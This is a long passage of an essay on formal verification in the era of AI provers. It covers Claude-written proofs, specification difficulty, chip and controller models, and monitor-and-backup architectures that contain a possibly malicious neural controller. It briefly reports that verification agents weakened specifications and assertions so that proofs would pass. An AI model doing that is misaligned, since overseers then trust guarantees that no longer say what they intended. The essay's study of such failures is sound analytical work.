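Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a broader and shallower project. Anthropic and Theorem had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes important open-source software. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. That is about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 entry points, the harnesses that pass test data to a library.

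Claude converted each library's fuzz tests into formal statements about RISC-V machine code and wrote the proofs, which Rocq checked. When a statement was false because the library had a bug, Claude fixed the bug and proved the corrected version.

RBC-Ukraine reports that the work turned up hundreds of hidden bugs. One was in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. In a decompression routine, a counter could drop below zero and cause the program to write outside its memory. A fault in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, and random testing is unlikely ever to produce the right 64 MB file. These libraries had already gone through automated testing, in some cases for years, so the project is strong evidence that proof finds errors that random testing misses.

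The guarantees are still narrow. They cover single-threaded RISC-V programs with all their libraries built in, running on a model of Linux. Most servers and phones use other processors and run many threads at once. The 64 MB limit excludes larger files, and the proofs cover only the calls that the harnesses make. Within those bounds, a proof rules out crashes and memory errors, the faults that attackers most often look for in a parser.

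### What a proof costs now

Before AI, verifying a small kernel was a major research project. seL4 had about 8,500 lines of C and 165,000 lines of Isabelle proof, according to *Software and Proof*, and the total has since grown to around a million handwritten lines. Its developers estimate that the original work took about 20 person-years, with roughly 11 spent on the kernel's proof and the rest on tools and libraries. The CompCert compiler took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*.

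xv6 is slightly smaller than seL4. Even if both researchers worked on nothing else for 102 days, that is about seven person-months, or roughly a thirty-fifth of seL4's total. The proof itself is far longer, with about 240 lines for each line of source code against seL4's 19. Length matters little when a machine writes and checks the proof, and some of it was deliberate, because the agents spelled out steps that a human would have left to slower automatic search.

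The comparison is somewhat tilted in favor of the newer project. seL4's developers had to invent methods that later teams could reuse, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich started with a mature proof assistant, an established logic for concurrent programs and an official RISC-V model. The two kernels' theorems also cover different things, and person-months don't include computing costs. But these differences don't fully explain a thirty-fivefold gap.

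Smaller jobs have become nearly automatic. In one experiment, an agent received written requirements for an interpreter of the 47 basic RISC-V instructions and then worked without human help. It separated the pure logic from the code that interacts with the outside world, wrote specifications and proofs for the logic in Rocq, and extracted ordinary C++. This took less than 30 minutes and produced 1,859 lines of verified Rocq and 2,848 lines of C++. The interpreter passed all 265 tests, but a language model had written the tests and the agent had written the specifications, so the same misreading of the RISC-V manual could have been in both and gone undetected.

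"We are verifying code faster than we can write it," says Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, as quoted by Lean. An earlier post, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, describes Claude Code completing many difficult steps alone but needing an expert to manage the project. The xv6 agents still needed an expert manager, although their project was much larger.

Yao (2026) wrote in May, in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, that verified code was still too expensive for most production use. The October results weaken that judgement but don't overturn it, because both came from specialists and one came from a company with its own frontier model. According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to make verifying critical components considerably cheaper, so cost evidently still matters.

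### Finding the rule is harder than following it

In December 2026 Anthropic published a test that comes close to measuring the value of a specification. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes the design. The researchers collected 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule without necessarily crashing. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from an image library, and four from two compression tools. The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the source code from before each fix and had to produce an input that makes the old and repaired versions behave differently.

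In half of the trials the model had only the code. In the others, the researchers also told it the rule that the bug broke. They compared four methods and ran each three times per bug:

| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |
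| Fuzzing with AI assistance | 0 | 1 |

An informal correctness proof argues in ordinary prose, without a proof checker, that code obeys a rule. A step that cannot be justified points to a possible bug. The method found every bug when it was given the rule and fewer than half when it was not. The reasoning was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from knowing which rule to check. Anthropic's researchers likewise describe forming the hypothesis from source code alone as a continuing challenge.

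The scores with a specification may be too high, because the researchers supplied exactly the rule that each bug broke, which is a strong hint about where to look. A full specification of SQLite would contain a great many rules, nearly all of which the code obeys, and the model would have to check each one. The scores from code alone may also be too high, because some of the bugs were in the newer models' training data. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed up to 2024 when asked about them without the code.

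The more serious objection is that models are rapidly getting better at inferring rules. In code review without hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory accounts for part of the rise, but on the nine bugs that no model recognised, they still found zero, one and five respectively. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers properties code ought to have and generates test inputs to try to violate them. The agent found real bugs in NumPy and Pandas, two of the most widely used Python packages. If this progress continues, agents might write most specifications as well as most proofs.

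AI agents will probably be able to infer what code is meant to do when its purpose is clear from its name, documentation and surroundings. But the code alone can't show that it differs from what its owner intended. Suppose a shop's program gives a customer with a 10% and a 20% discount a total of 30% off, whereas applying the discounts one after the other would give 28%. An agent that infers the rule from the program will infer 30% and prove that the program follows it. Either total may be correct, so someone at the shop has to decide. Maaz and colleagues likewise needed extensive manual validation before they reported the bugs they had found.

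Mathematics rarely has this problem. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis an Anthropic mathematician found with Claude in November 2026 takes up about 17 million lines of Lean. The statement it proves is short, and mathematicians agreed on it long ago. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that when agents formalised the theorem, a tool confirmed that the statement they had proved matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Payroll systems have no comparable library to check a specification against.

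Even expert readers can disagree about how to formalise a short English description. In the CLEVER benchmark, a model turns such descriptions into Lean specifications, and CLEVER accepts a specification only if the model can show that it is equivalent to a hidden reference. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran Claude Code on CLEVER and judged 98.8% of its specifications arguably valid, but the benchmark accepted only 81.3%. About one in six was therefore defensible but did not pass as a match for the reference. CLEVER's problems are small textbook-style functions, and a description of a hospital's booking system leaves far more room for interpretation.

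Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, raises the same difficulty about start-ups that hope to verify the world's software. Somebody must write the specification before an AI system can prove anything, and designers cannot foresee everything that will happen once people start using an application. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded one of the start-ups, replies that AI has just settled famous open conjectures and that the same formal methods apply to software. This answers doubts about whether the proofs are feasible, but not the point about specifications, because a conjecture already states what has to be proved.

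A better reply comes from the xv6 project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes gave agents a rough specification that they expected to be wrong and told them to prove it anyway. They could see from where the proof failed which case they had overlooked. In the three hardest parts of the kernel, they needed three attempts to find a workable formulation, and they learned something about the problem from each failure. When proofs take less work, specifications therefore do too, provided that the people involved know enough to recognise the right one.

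### Which code suits this approach

Parsers are among the best candidates for verification. They handle untrusted data, so crashes and memory errors matter, and an existing fuzz test can supply the specification. Many also have a published format that defines correct output and a matching encoder, which adds a round-trip property to prove: decoding an encoded value returns the original. Cryptographic code is at least as suitable, because its standards are precise, it is mostly arithmetic, and its users already expect proofs.

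Compilers have an exact specification, which is to preserve the meaning of the source program. Their type systems add rules that can be stated in a sentence, such as Rust's guarantee that safe code never accesses freed memory. AI systems seem to perform best with rules this clear. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's December work used informal correctness proofs to find several dozen type-safety problems in the Rust compiler and more than 100 bugs in the eBPF verifier, the part of Linux that checks whether a small program can safely run inside the kernel.

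Kernels are larger and messier, but their main requirements, such as keeping processes out of each other's memory, are the same for every user. The xv6 result shows that two experts with agents can now verify a small kernel in a few months. Linux is thousands of times larger and changes daily, so we can only guess whether the same approach would work on it.

Business applications are mostly a poor fit for formal verification because their rules are scattered across contracts, tax law, old emails and the habits of the accounts department, and some of them contradict each other. An agent can still prove that such a program doesn't crash, which is useful, but it can't prove that the program charges customers correctly until somebody has defined the correct charge for every case, including those nobody has considered yet.

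Verification depends on whether people have written the rules down, not on whether the software is technical. The Lean package index Reservoir lists a verified timer for conference talks, a small web application whose developers described it as a state machine with 17 kinds of action. That description gave them definite properties to prove, including how undo and redo behave.

Finance offers a harder case. On the Monad blockchain, every transaction the network accepts must still be able to pay its fees when it runs. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that a model of the system follows this rule. The rule is complicated because accounts normally have to keep a reserve but may sometimes spend from it, depending on their recent activity. Writing the proof by hand took four person-weeks in July 2025. Category Labs would not be surprised if agents could now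 do more than 95% of that work, but the designers would still have to decide when an account may spend its reserve.

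## Accurate models: chips and physical controllers

Programs run on processors, which engineers build to follow an exact specification. A controller for a water tank or a car also has to cope with wear, weather and other drivers, which have no such specification. A proof about the controller is therefore only as reliable as its assumptions about how they can behave.

A model is accurate for a given property if it leaves out no behaviour that could make the property fail. It is precise if it allows little behaviour that never happens in the real system. For example, a forecast of "between 0 and 40 degrees tomorrow" is usually accurate but very imprecise, while "17.3 degrees" is precise but usually wrong. A proof needs an accurate model, and precision only affects how useful the proof is.

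### A tank that must not overflow

Take a 100-litre tank. Water enters at up to 6 litres a second, a controller reads the level every second, and the inlet valve takes 2 seconds to close. The controller starts to close the valve at the first reading above 82 litres. At worst, one reading is exactly 82, so the controller does nothing. Another 6 litres arrive before the next reading and 12 more while the valve closes:

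$$82 + 6 + 12 = 100$$

The tank is full to the brim and does not overflow. The model behind this sum is crude. A closing valve lets in less and less water, but the sum assumes the full 6 litres a second until the last instant. That does no harm, because the model allows everything the real tank does and some things it never does. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation. If $R$ is the set of real behaviours and $M$ the set that the model allows, then

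$$R \subseteq M \ \text{ and }\ \forall b \in M.\ \Phi(b) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall b \in R.\ \Phi(b)$$

So whatever engineers prove for every behaviour in the model also holds for every real one.

Suppose a second pump sometimes starts and raises the inflow to 9 litres a second. The level can then reach 82 + 9 + 18 = 109 litres. The proof is still valid, but it describes a tank with a smaller inflow, so it offers no protection here. A more precise model might have the same fault. A simulator fitted to a year of data could predict the inflow to the nearest tenth of a litre and still be wrong about the second pump if the two pumps never ran together that year.

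The engineers can fix this by allowing for a larger inflow, but the tank then holds less in normal use. With an inflow of up to $q$ litres a second, the controller must act when the tank reaches $100 - 3q$ litres, so raising the limit from 6 to 9 litres a second lowers the threshold from 82 to 73 litres. If the engineers allow for more than about 33 litres a second, no threshold works, and the verifier rejects a tank that may be safe. Much of the skill in modelling is choosing limits loose enough to be true but tight enough to leave the machine usable.

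Critics of guaranteed-safe AI sometimes object that a proof about the physical world would need complete data on the world's starting state. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that only models that predict exactly what will happen need such data. The tank proof supports this, since it needs only one reading of 82 litres or less and holds for any inflow up to the limit.

### Why digital logic is the easiest thing to model

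Transistor voltages vary continuously, and they change with temperature, with age and from one chip to the next. Designers work hard to make this variation irrelevant. Any voltage in an upper band counts as a 1, and any voltage in a lower band counts as a 0. Each gate's output falls well inside one of the bands, so small disturbances die out instead of adding up. A clock gives the signals time to settle before the next part of the circuit reads them. The circuit therefore moves between a finite number of states by fixed rules, and Boolean logic describes it almost perfectly.

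The model of a chip also exists before the chip does. Engineers write a design in a hardware description language, software helps turn it into a layout of transistors, and the manufacturer discards chips that don't behave as the description requires. A scientist modelling a river, by contrast, has to adjust the model until it fits the river.

Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues caution in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009) that engineers cannot always model a chip's electrical and physical effects accurately in advance, which is one reason they test the first manufactured samples so heavily.

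### The Pentium division error

Good models of logic existed in 1993, but nobody had used one to prove that Intel's new Pentium processor divided correctly. The Pentium worked out quotients much as people do long division, but in base 4. At each step it chose a digit, subtracted that multiple of the divisor from the remainder, and multiplied what was left by 4. The digits ran from −2 to 2, so a negative digit could correct a guess that was slightly too high. Because a rough guess was good enough, the circuit could look the digit up in a table of 2,048 entries, using only the leading bits of the remainder and divisor. Five of the entries were 0 when they should have been 2.

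*Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) works through what happened next. Suppose the divisor is about 1.125 and the remainder about 3. The right digit is 2, so the circuit should subtract 2.25 and multiply the remaining 0.75 by 4. If the digit is 0 instead, the circuit subtracts nothing, and the remainder becomes 12. The register holds only values between −8 and 8, so 12 wraps round to −4, as the sum did in the faulty pump limiter. The next digit is also 0, and −16 wraps round to 0. The circuit has now lost the whole remainder, so the rest of the quotient is wrong.

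Intel's Pentium chip got about one in nine billion random divisions wrong. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the chip under a microscope, Intel's testers found the problem in May 1994 and the company thought it trivial. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician working on prime numbers, made it public that autumn. Intel first offered new chips only to customers who could show they needed the accuracy, then gave in and replaced all the flawed chips at a cost of $475 million.

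Intel had estimated that an average user would meet the error once in 27,000 years. Such estimates also depend on a model, in this case of the numbers that people divide. The one-in-nine-billion rate assumes that these numbers are random. Pratt tried small whole numbers with a millionth subtracted, which resemble the slightly inexact values that real calculations produce. About one in 400 of these divisions had a relative error of at least one in a million.

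Intel said a faulty script had left five entries out of the table. The microscope study found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and traced them to a mathematical mistake in working out the edge of the table. Pratt had suspected something similar. The difference matters for verification because comparing the chip with its design would have exposed entries lost by a script, but not a mathematical mistake in the design itself. The designers could have found such a mistake only by checking that the table always leads to the right quotient.

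Ordinary testing had a weakness here, because engineers who believe that a table entry is unreachable don't write a test to reach it. Pratt also argues that a hand-checked proof can be worse than no proof, since it may persuade engineers that a machine-checked proof would add little.

### Proof in place of testing at Intel

Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) say that arithmetic has been a focus of formal verification at Intel ever since. At first, Intel used proof in addition to its usual tests. For the Core i7, it used proof as the main check on the whole execution cluster, the section of the processor that carries out the computation for more than 2,700 kinds of microinstruction. The team still ran some simple and some demanding tests, but dropped coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list all the interesting situations they can think of and steer random inputs towards them.

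Testing could not realistically cover such a design. A single instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has $2^{160}$ possible pairs of inputs. Simulation of the full chip ran at two or three clock cycles a second, compared with 2.66 billion on the finished processor. Kaivola and colleagues estimate that all the simulation a large server farm did before manufacture amounted to a few minutes of real use.

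Their main technique was symbolic simulation. In an ordinary simulation each wire carries a 0 or a 1, but in a symbolic one it can carry a formula, so one run covers every input at once. When the formulas grow too large to handle, the tool replaces some of them with X, meaning "could be either". An AND gate with inputs 0 and X outputs 0, because the unknown input makes no difference, while 1 and X give X. A simulation with X's covers every real run of the circuit and some impossible ones, so an answer that is right despite the X's is also right on the chip. Such a simulation is a sound over-approximation, like the tank whose valve lets in full flow until it shuts.

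For each microinstruction $op$, the team proved a statement of the form

$$\text{assumptions} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{result} = \mathrm{spec}(op, \text{source data})$$

Some of the assumptions concerned the rest of the processor, which was the cluster's environment. The engineers had not proved these, so they automatically turned each one into a checker that ran during simulations of the full chip and reported any violation. The checkers found enough violations that the team refined many assumptions. Other projects could use the same method, which is a good way to find inaccuracies in a model, though it cannot prove that a model is accurate.

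The work took about 20 person-years, perhaps slightly more than testing would have. Three bugs reached the manufactured chip, the fewest of any cluster. One arose because the specification wrongly treated a condition as irrelevant. Another was in logic the engineers had not yet verified. The third came from the agreement between the execution and memory clusters. The execution cluster followed the agreement correctly, but the agreement itself led to the wrong kind of error signal. Tests of the full chip caught two other bugs that the proofs had missed. None of the five came from a wrong model of how logic gates behave.

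Engineers still used simulation for much of the work. The units that fetch and schedule instructions and manage memory depend heavily on one another, so symbolic simulation works less well on them than on self-contained arithmetic. Even in the execution cluster, engineers had to list about 800 facts that always hold, largely because the design switches off idle clocks to save power. Twelve years later, Bar Kama and Kaivola still described symbolic simulation as the main formal method for the same cluster, and they had also begun using it to look for data leaks.

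### AI and the specifications of chips

Verification engineers spend much of their effort stating what a circuit should do, usually as assertions such as "a grant follows every request within three clock cycles", which a tool then tries to prove or refute. *From Language to Logic* (2026) reports that language models asked directly for assertions often use signal names that don't exist or get the clock, reset or timing wrong. Its agent first looks up the design's structure, then uses a formal tool's results to repair the assertions.

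Such repairs will mostly be improvements, but an agent could also weaken an assertion to make it pass, for example by changing three cycles to five because the circuit takes five. The xv6 agents weakened their specifications in the same way. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) warns that tools can accept assertions, tests and proofs that don't fully capture what the designers intended. It finds language models most useful for proposing and searching, while solvers and simulators supply the evidence.

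### An error in the official RISC-V model

Software proofs rely on a published model of the processor's behaviour, and even a good model can contain mistakes. RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V standard, has adopted a formal model written in a language called Sail, and the xv6 kernel proof depends on that model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the model when they could not finish proving a fact about page tables, which processors use to translate a program's addresses into physical ones.

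When a program uses a page of memory, the processor records this by setting a bit in the page's table entry. In the Sail model, the processor wrote the whole entry back without checking that it was still valid. One processor core could delete an entry to free the memory, and another could then write the old entry back, restoring access to memory that the kernel treated as free. The model's maintainers agreed that this was an error. The fix combines the check and the write into one indivisible step.

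The bug was found because the model allowed behaviour that the real system doesn't have. Such behaviour makes a proof fail, and people investigate failed proofs. If a model instead omits something real, the proof becomes easier and nobody has a reason to look. Anyone auditing a world model should therefore spend most of their time checking what it rules out.

The xv6 theorem assumes that each core's writes reach memory in the order the core made them, although other cores may read them late or out of order. The RISC-V standard also allows chips with looser ordering rules, and the theorem doesn't apply to those. Extending a model to allow more behaviors after the proofs are written can be laborious. Earlier versions of the xv6 proofs assumed even stricter rules, and an agent trying to adapt the most difficult proofs was stuck for about two days, until other agents reviewed its design.

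### Caliptra and the memory next door

Caliptra is an open-source "root of trust", a block of circuitry and code inside a larger chip. CHIPS Alliance describes it as a design for data-centre processors, where it measures the software that starts up and gives outsiders evidence of what is running. CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists the partners as Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. Caliptra has had more scrutiny than most hardware. Microsoft mentions independent reviews and formal verification by third-party firms.

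OSV's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) describes a serious flaw that became public in August 2026. During an update, Caliptra checks new firmware in a staging area and then loads it into its own memory. The code did not confirm that the staging area was at the address fixed by the chip's configuration. An attacker who already controlled the firmware of a companion controller on the chip could supply a different address, in memory the controller could write to, and swap the firmware after the check succeeded but before Caliptra loaded it. Caliptra would still report the fingerprint of the firmware it had checked. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's AI code review found a flaw in Caliptra's update process with the same effect, probably this one, and that a patch was out by December.

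A proof that Caliptra rejects every wrongly signed image could be correct and still miss this attack if it assumed that memory stays the same between the check and the load. That assumption is so natural that an engineer might make it without noticing. An accurate model lets every component with access to that memory write to it at any moment. The logic of a chip is easy to model, but a block inside the chip also has an environment, which other companies may have designed.

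### Barrier certificates

For a physical plant, the usual model is an equation for how the state changes:

$$\dot{x} = f(x, u, d), \qquad d \in D$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the controller's command, and $d$ is a disturbance, such as wind or inflow, that can take any value in the set $D$. The system could follow infinitely many paths, and no computer can simulate them all. It doesn't have to if someone can find a barrier certificate, a function $B$ that separates the safe paths from danger. With the controller's rule $u(x)$ in place, $B$ must meet three conditions:

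- $B(x) \le 0$ in every state where the system may start.
- $B(x) > 0$ in every unsafe state.
- $\nabla B(x) \cdot f(x, u(x), d) \le 0$ for every state $x$ and every $d$ in $D$, so that $B$ never increases.

A quantity that starts at or below zero and never rises cannot become positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

The tank has a simple certificate. Let $L$ be the level, and let $\tau$ be the number of seconds for which water might still flow in if the controller begins closing the valve at the next reading. Then

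$$B = L + 6\tau - 100$$

Just after a reading of 82 litres or less, $\tau$ is 3, which allows one second until the next reading and two for the valve. $B$ is then at most 82 + 18 − 100 = 0. $L$ rises by at most 6 a second and $\tau$ falls by 1 a second, so $B$ cannot rise between jumps. If the next reading is above 82, the valve begins to close and $\tau$ falls to zero. Otherwise, $\tau$ jumps back to 3, and $B$ is again at most zero. (Systems with jumps like this must also meet the condition that no jump takes $B$ above zero.) An overflow would make $B$ positive, so it cannot happen.

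As with other proofs, any method of finding a certificate will do. Engineers can use optimisation software to search for polynomials, or train a neural network to act as $B$ and have a solver check the conditions. Either way, the set $D$ remains an assumption. If $D$ only goes up to 6 and the pumps can deliver 9, the certificate doesn't guarantee that the real system is safe.

### The main controller, the monitor and the backup

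Most people who want AI to run a plant want it for performance, and they would like to use a large neural network that nobody can verify. The simplex architecture lets them do this by pairing the network, as the main controller, with a simple, cautious, verified backup controller. A monitor checks each command from the network before it takes effect.

Suppose engineers have a barrier certificate $B$ for the backup. The states with $B \le 0$ are then recoverable, meaning that the backup can keep the system safe from there on. The monitor lets the network's command through only if every state the command could lead to by the next check is also recoverable. Otherwise the backup takes over. The system starts in a recoverable state and stays in one, whichever controller is acting, so it is always safe. This argument doesn't depend on how the network behaves, so the network could be faulty or even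 malicious, provided that it can act only through the monitor.

For the tank, the network might decide when to run the pumps to take advantage of cheap electricity, and the backup would be the rule that closes the valve. The monitor only has to look a second or so ahead. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this feature to answer the complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods, since a short period is enough if the system can recover at the end of it.

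The arrangement works only if the backup controller can reach a safe state. It can shut a tank's valve or stop a lathe, but it has to keep an aircraft flying until it can land. The backup must also be able to recover from a wide range of states. Otherwise it will keep taking over, and the operators will be tempted to switch it off.

A second kind of monitor detects errors in the model. The same article gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was hard to model, so the robot's developers approximated it with three extra springs. Nobody has proved a limit on the error of this approximation, but a monitor could detect when the real ball moves differently than predicted and switch to a backup.

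Whether that works depends on timing. Suppose the inflow to the tank jumps to 9 litres a second just after a reading of 73. The next reading is 82, a rise of 9, which is impossible under the model. The monitor closes the valve at once, 18 more litres come in, and the level stops at exactly 100. If the jump comes just after a reading of 82, the next reading is 91, and the tank overflows by 9 litres even though the monitor reacts just as quickly. To be sure of catching a modelling error in time, engineers need a margin for it, and to choose the margin they have to guess how large the error might be.

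### What the ACAS Xu proofs covered

Sometimes engineers want to verify the network itself. The best-known attempt concerns ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An early version looked up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Each had six layers of 50 units between the inputs and the advice, and about 13,000 adjustable numbers.

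Each unit passes on a positive input and outputs zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of units on and off, the network is a linear function, but 300 units have up to $2^{300}$ patterns. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that avoids most of these patterns by delaying fixing each unit as on or off for as long as possible. They tested ten properties, including that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Of the properties it could finish checking, the solver proved most and found counterexamples to some.

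Solvers like this one treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but a computer rounds every result. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this difference to find pictures that image classifiers got wrong, although a verifier had certified that no such pictures existed. Some newer verifiers write out proofs that another program can recheck in exact arithmetic. This removes rounding errors from the proof, but the network still rounds when it runs, so the model of the network has to include that rounding.

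The other problem was that the verified properties concerned the network's advice, so they did not guarantee that the aircraft would avoid a collision. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran modelled the networks together with the aircraft's motion and checked whether collisions could occur. They found cases in which the aircraft collided, even under generous assumptions, including perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

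Neural-network verifiers have become far more powerful since Reluplex. By 2025 the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, could handle some networks with millions of adjustable numbers, but large language models have hundreds of billions or more. The typical result is also quite limited, for instance that no tiny change to one particular photograph changes a classifier's answer. Faster tools would help with size, and AI may well supply them, but it is less clear what they would prove about a language model. For controllers, it seems more useful to prove things about the monitor and the backup, because those properties describe the tank or the aircraft.

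### The Mars lander

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed-safe AI, uses the Perseverance mission to argue that physical guarantees differ from software guarantees. The craft landed on Mars in 2021 with formally verified software. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes him as saying that the guarantee was only that the software would not fail because of bugs in its code. It didn't cover the landing, the mission or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson expects proofs about the physical world to cover, at best, rough approximations of it over short periods.

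In her reply, Nora Ammann accepts that the guarantees apply to a model. She argues that a rough approximation is enough if it is sound, that a model can often ignore fine detail, and that monitors and backups add protection where the model is wrong. She concedes that the systems people verify today are simpler than the ones she hopes for, and that verifying them takes a great deal of labour. Her case depends on AI greatly reducing the labour of modelling.

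Ammann is right in general. As the tank example shows, we can prove something reliable about water without describing water very well. But Dickson's case, a Mars landing, is hard, and the reply doesn't make it easier. To prove that a craft will land safely, engineers would need firm limits on the wind, the density of the air, the strength of the parachute and the ground beneath, on a planet where they can take few measurements. Limits wide enough to be certain might rule out every possible landing. A backup controller would not help much either, since a falling craft cannot stop and wait. AI can speed up the writing of such a model, but engineers would still need the missing measurements from Mars.

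### From circuits to traffic

A block of digital logic nearly meets the accurate-model condition, because its designers chose the rules it follows and the factory builds it to follow them. The remaining errors are mostly in specifications and at the edges of the block. Circuit design should therefore be among the best uses of guaranteed-safe AI.

Plant control comes next, because tanks, boilers and machine tools obey well-understood physics, engineers can measure their limits, and most of them have a safe state. The limits change when a pump wears or a contractor fits a larger one, so the guarantee holds only while somebody keeps checking that the model's numbers are correct. Operators already do this kind of check routinely for pressure vessels and lifts.

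Road traffic is much harder, and the simplest case shows why. A car follows another, both at speed $v$. The driver or computer takes $t$ seconds to react, the following car can brake at $b$ or harder, and the car ahead can brake at no more than $a$. A safe gap is then

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 metres a second, with half a second to react and braking of 6 and 9 metres per second squared, the required gap is 15 + 75 − 50 = 40 metres. The theorem is sound and useful, but if the road is icy and $b$ is really 2, the gap has to be 190 metres. The model also leaves out the case where the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops far more abruptly than any brakes could manage.

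Oncoming traffic is a harder case. On an ordinary two-lane road, cars pass within a couple of metres of each other, and either driver could swerve at the last moment. An accurate model must allow for this, because drivers do fall asleep, and in such a model no way of driving is provably safe. Designers can get round this by proving a different property. In 2017 the company Mobileye proposed rules under which an automated car never causes a collision, provided that it keeps certain distances and reacts in certain ways. That is worth proving, but it doesn't guarantee that other drivers won't hit the car.

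Ammann's article lists passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles as present or near-term applications, but they differ widely in how accurately they can be modelled. Rails confine a train to one line, signals control which train may enter each section, and a train that loses its signal can usually brake and wait. A railway is therefore much closer to the tank than to the road, except at level crossings, where the model must also include drivers.

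## Bounded adversaries: what proofs have stopped and what they have missed

The proof about the water tank allows the inflow to rise and fall at the worst possible moments, as long as it stays within 6 litres a second. It therefore still holds if an attacker controls the inflow within that limit. But an attacker will also look for ways to exceed the limit, which a pump does only when something breaks.

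An adversary is bounded if everything it can do is in the threat model, the list of attacker actions that the proof covers. Its intelligence, patience and budget can be unlimited.

### Why skill makes no difference inside the model

Let $A$ be the set of actions in the threat model. An attack is a sequence of these actions, and a security proof has the form

$$\forall n.\ \forall a_1, \dots, a_n \in A.\ \ \Phi \text{ holds after } a_1, \dots, a_n$$

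A brilliant attacker is better than a clumsy one only at choosing a sequence. The theorem covers every sequence, so this skill gives no advantage.

Testing gives no such protection, because attackers can search for inputs that the testers missed. Better attackers therefore reduce the assurance that testing gives, but not the assurance that a proof gives if $A$ is complete.

If the attacker can also perform an action $b$ not in $A$, the theorem does not cover attacks that use $b$. The system might survive such an attack, but only by luck or because of some other defence.

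### The standard attacker on a network

Researchers who verify communication protocols mostly use a threat model that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao proposed in the early 1980s. The attacker controls the whole network and can read, block, delay, alter and replay any message, or send new ones to anybody. But it cannot break encryption. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, call this second part the assumption of perfect cryptography. If $K$ is everything the attacker knows, and $\{m\}_k$ is the message $m$ encrypted with the key $k$, then the only way to open an encrypted message is

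$$\{m\}_k \in K \ \land\ k \in K \;\Rightarrow\; m \in K$$

Suppose a phone opens a garage door by sending the word "open", encrypted with a key that only the phone and the door have. An attacker can't read or forge this message, but can record it and send it again later. A protocol verifier would find this attack quickly, because replaying messages is in $A$. The usual repair is for the door to send a fresh random number as a challenge and open only if that number comes back encrypted. Old recordings contain old numbers, so they no longer work. The verifier can now prove that, whatever anyone does to the network, the door opens only if the phone has answered that challenge, though the model still excludes physical attacks such as forcing the door with a crowbar.

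The Dolev–Yao model gives the attacker more control over the network than any real attacker has, so its treatment of the network is a sound over-approximation. But the model also assumes perfect encryption. Real encryption can fail when people use it wrongly, so a real attacker may be able to do things the model rules out.

### The HACMS programme

In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid researchers to rebuild the software of several vehicles and a "Red Team" of professional hackers to attack the results. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a threat model in which attackers know everything about the vehicle, including its source code, but have no physical access to it, and the hardware works correctly. The programme concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker could launch them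 against many vehicles at once.

The two aircraft were a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) describes two more assumptions made by the engineers who rebuilt them. The first was that attackers can always jam the radio, so nobody can guarantee that commands arrive. The second was that every command from an authorised operator is legitimate, even one that crashes the aircraft, because a military operator may have a reason to give it. Anyone who stole an operator's identity could therefore do whatever the operator could.

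The Red Team began with six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles and broke into all of them. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. It broke into the helicopter in less than an hour through configuration and memory errors in third-party components. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

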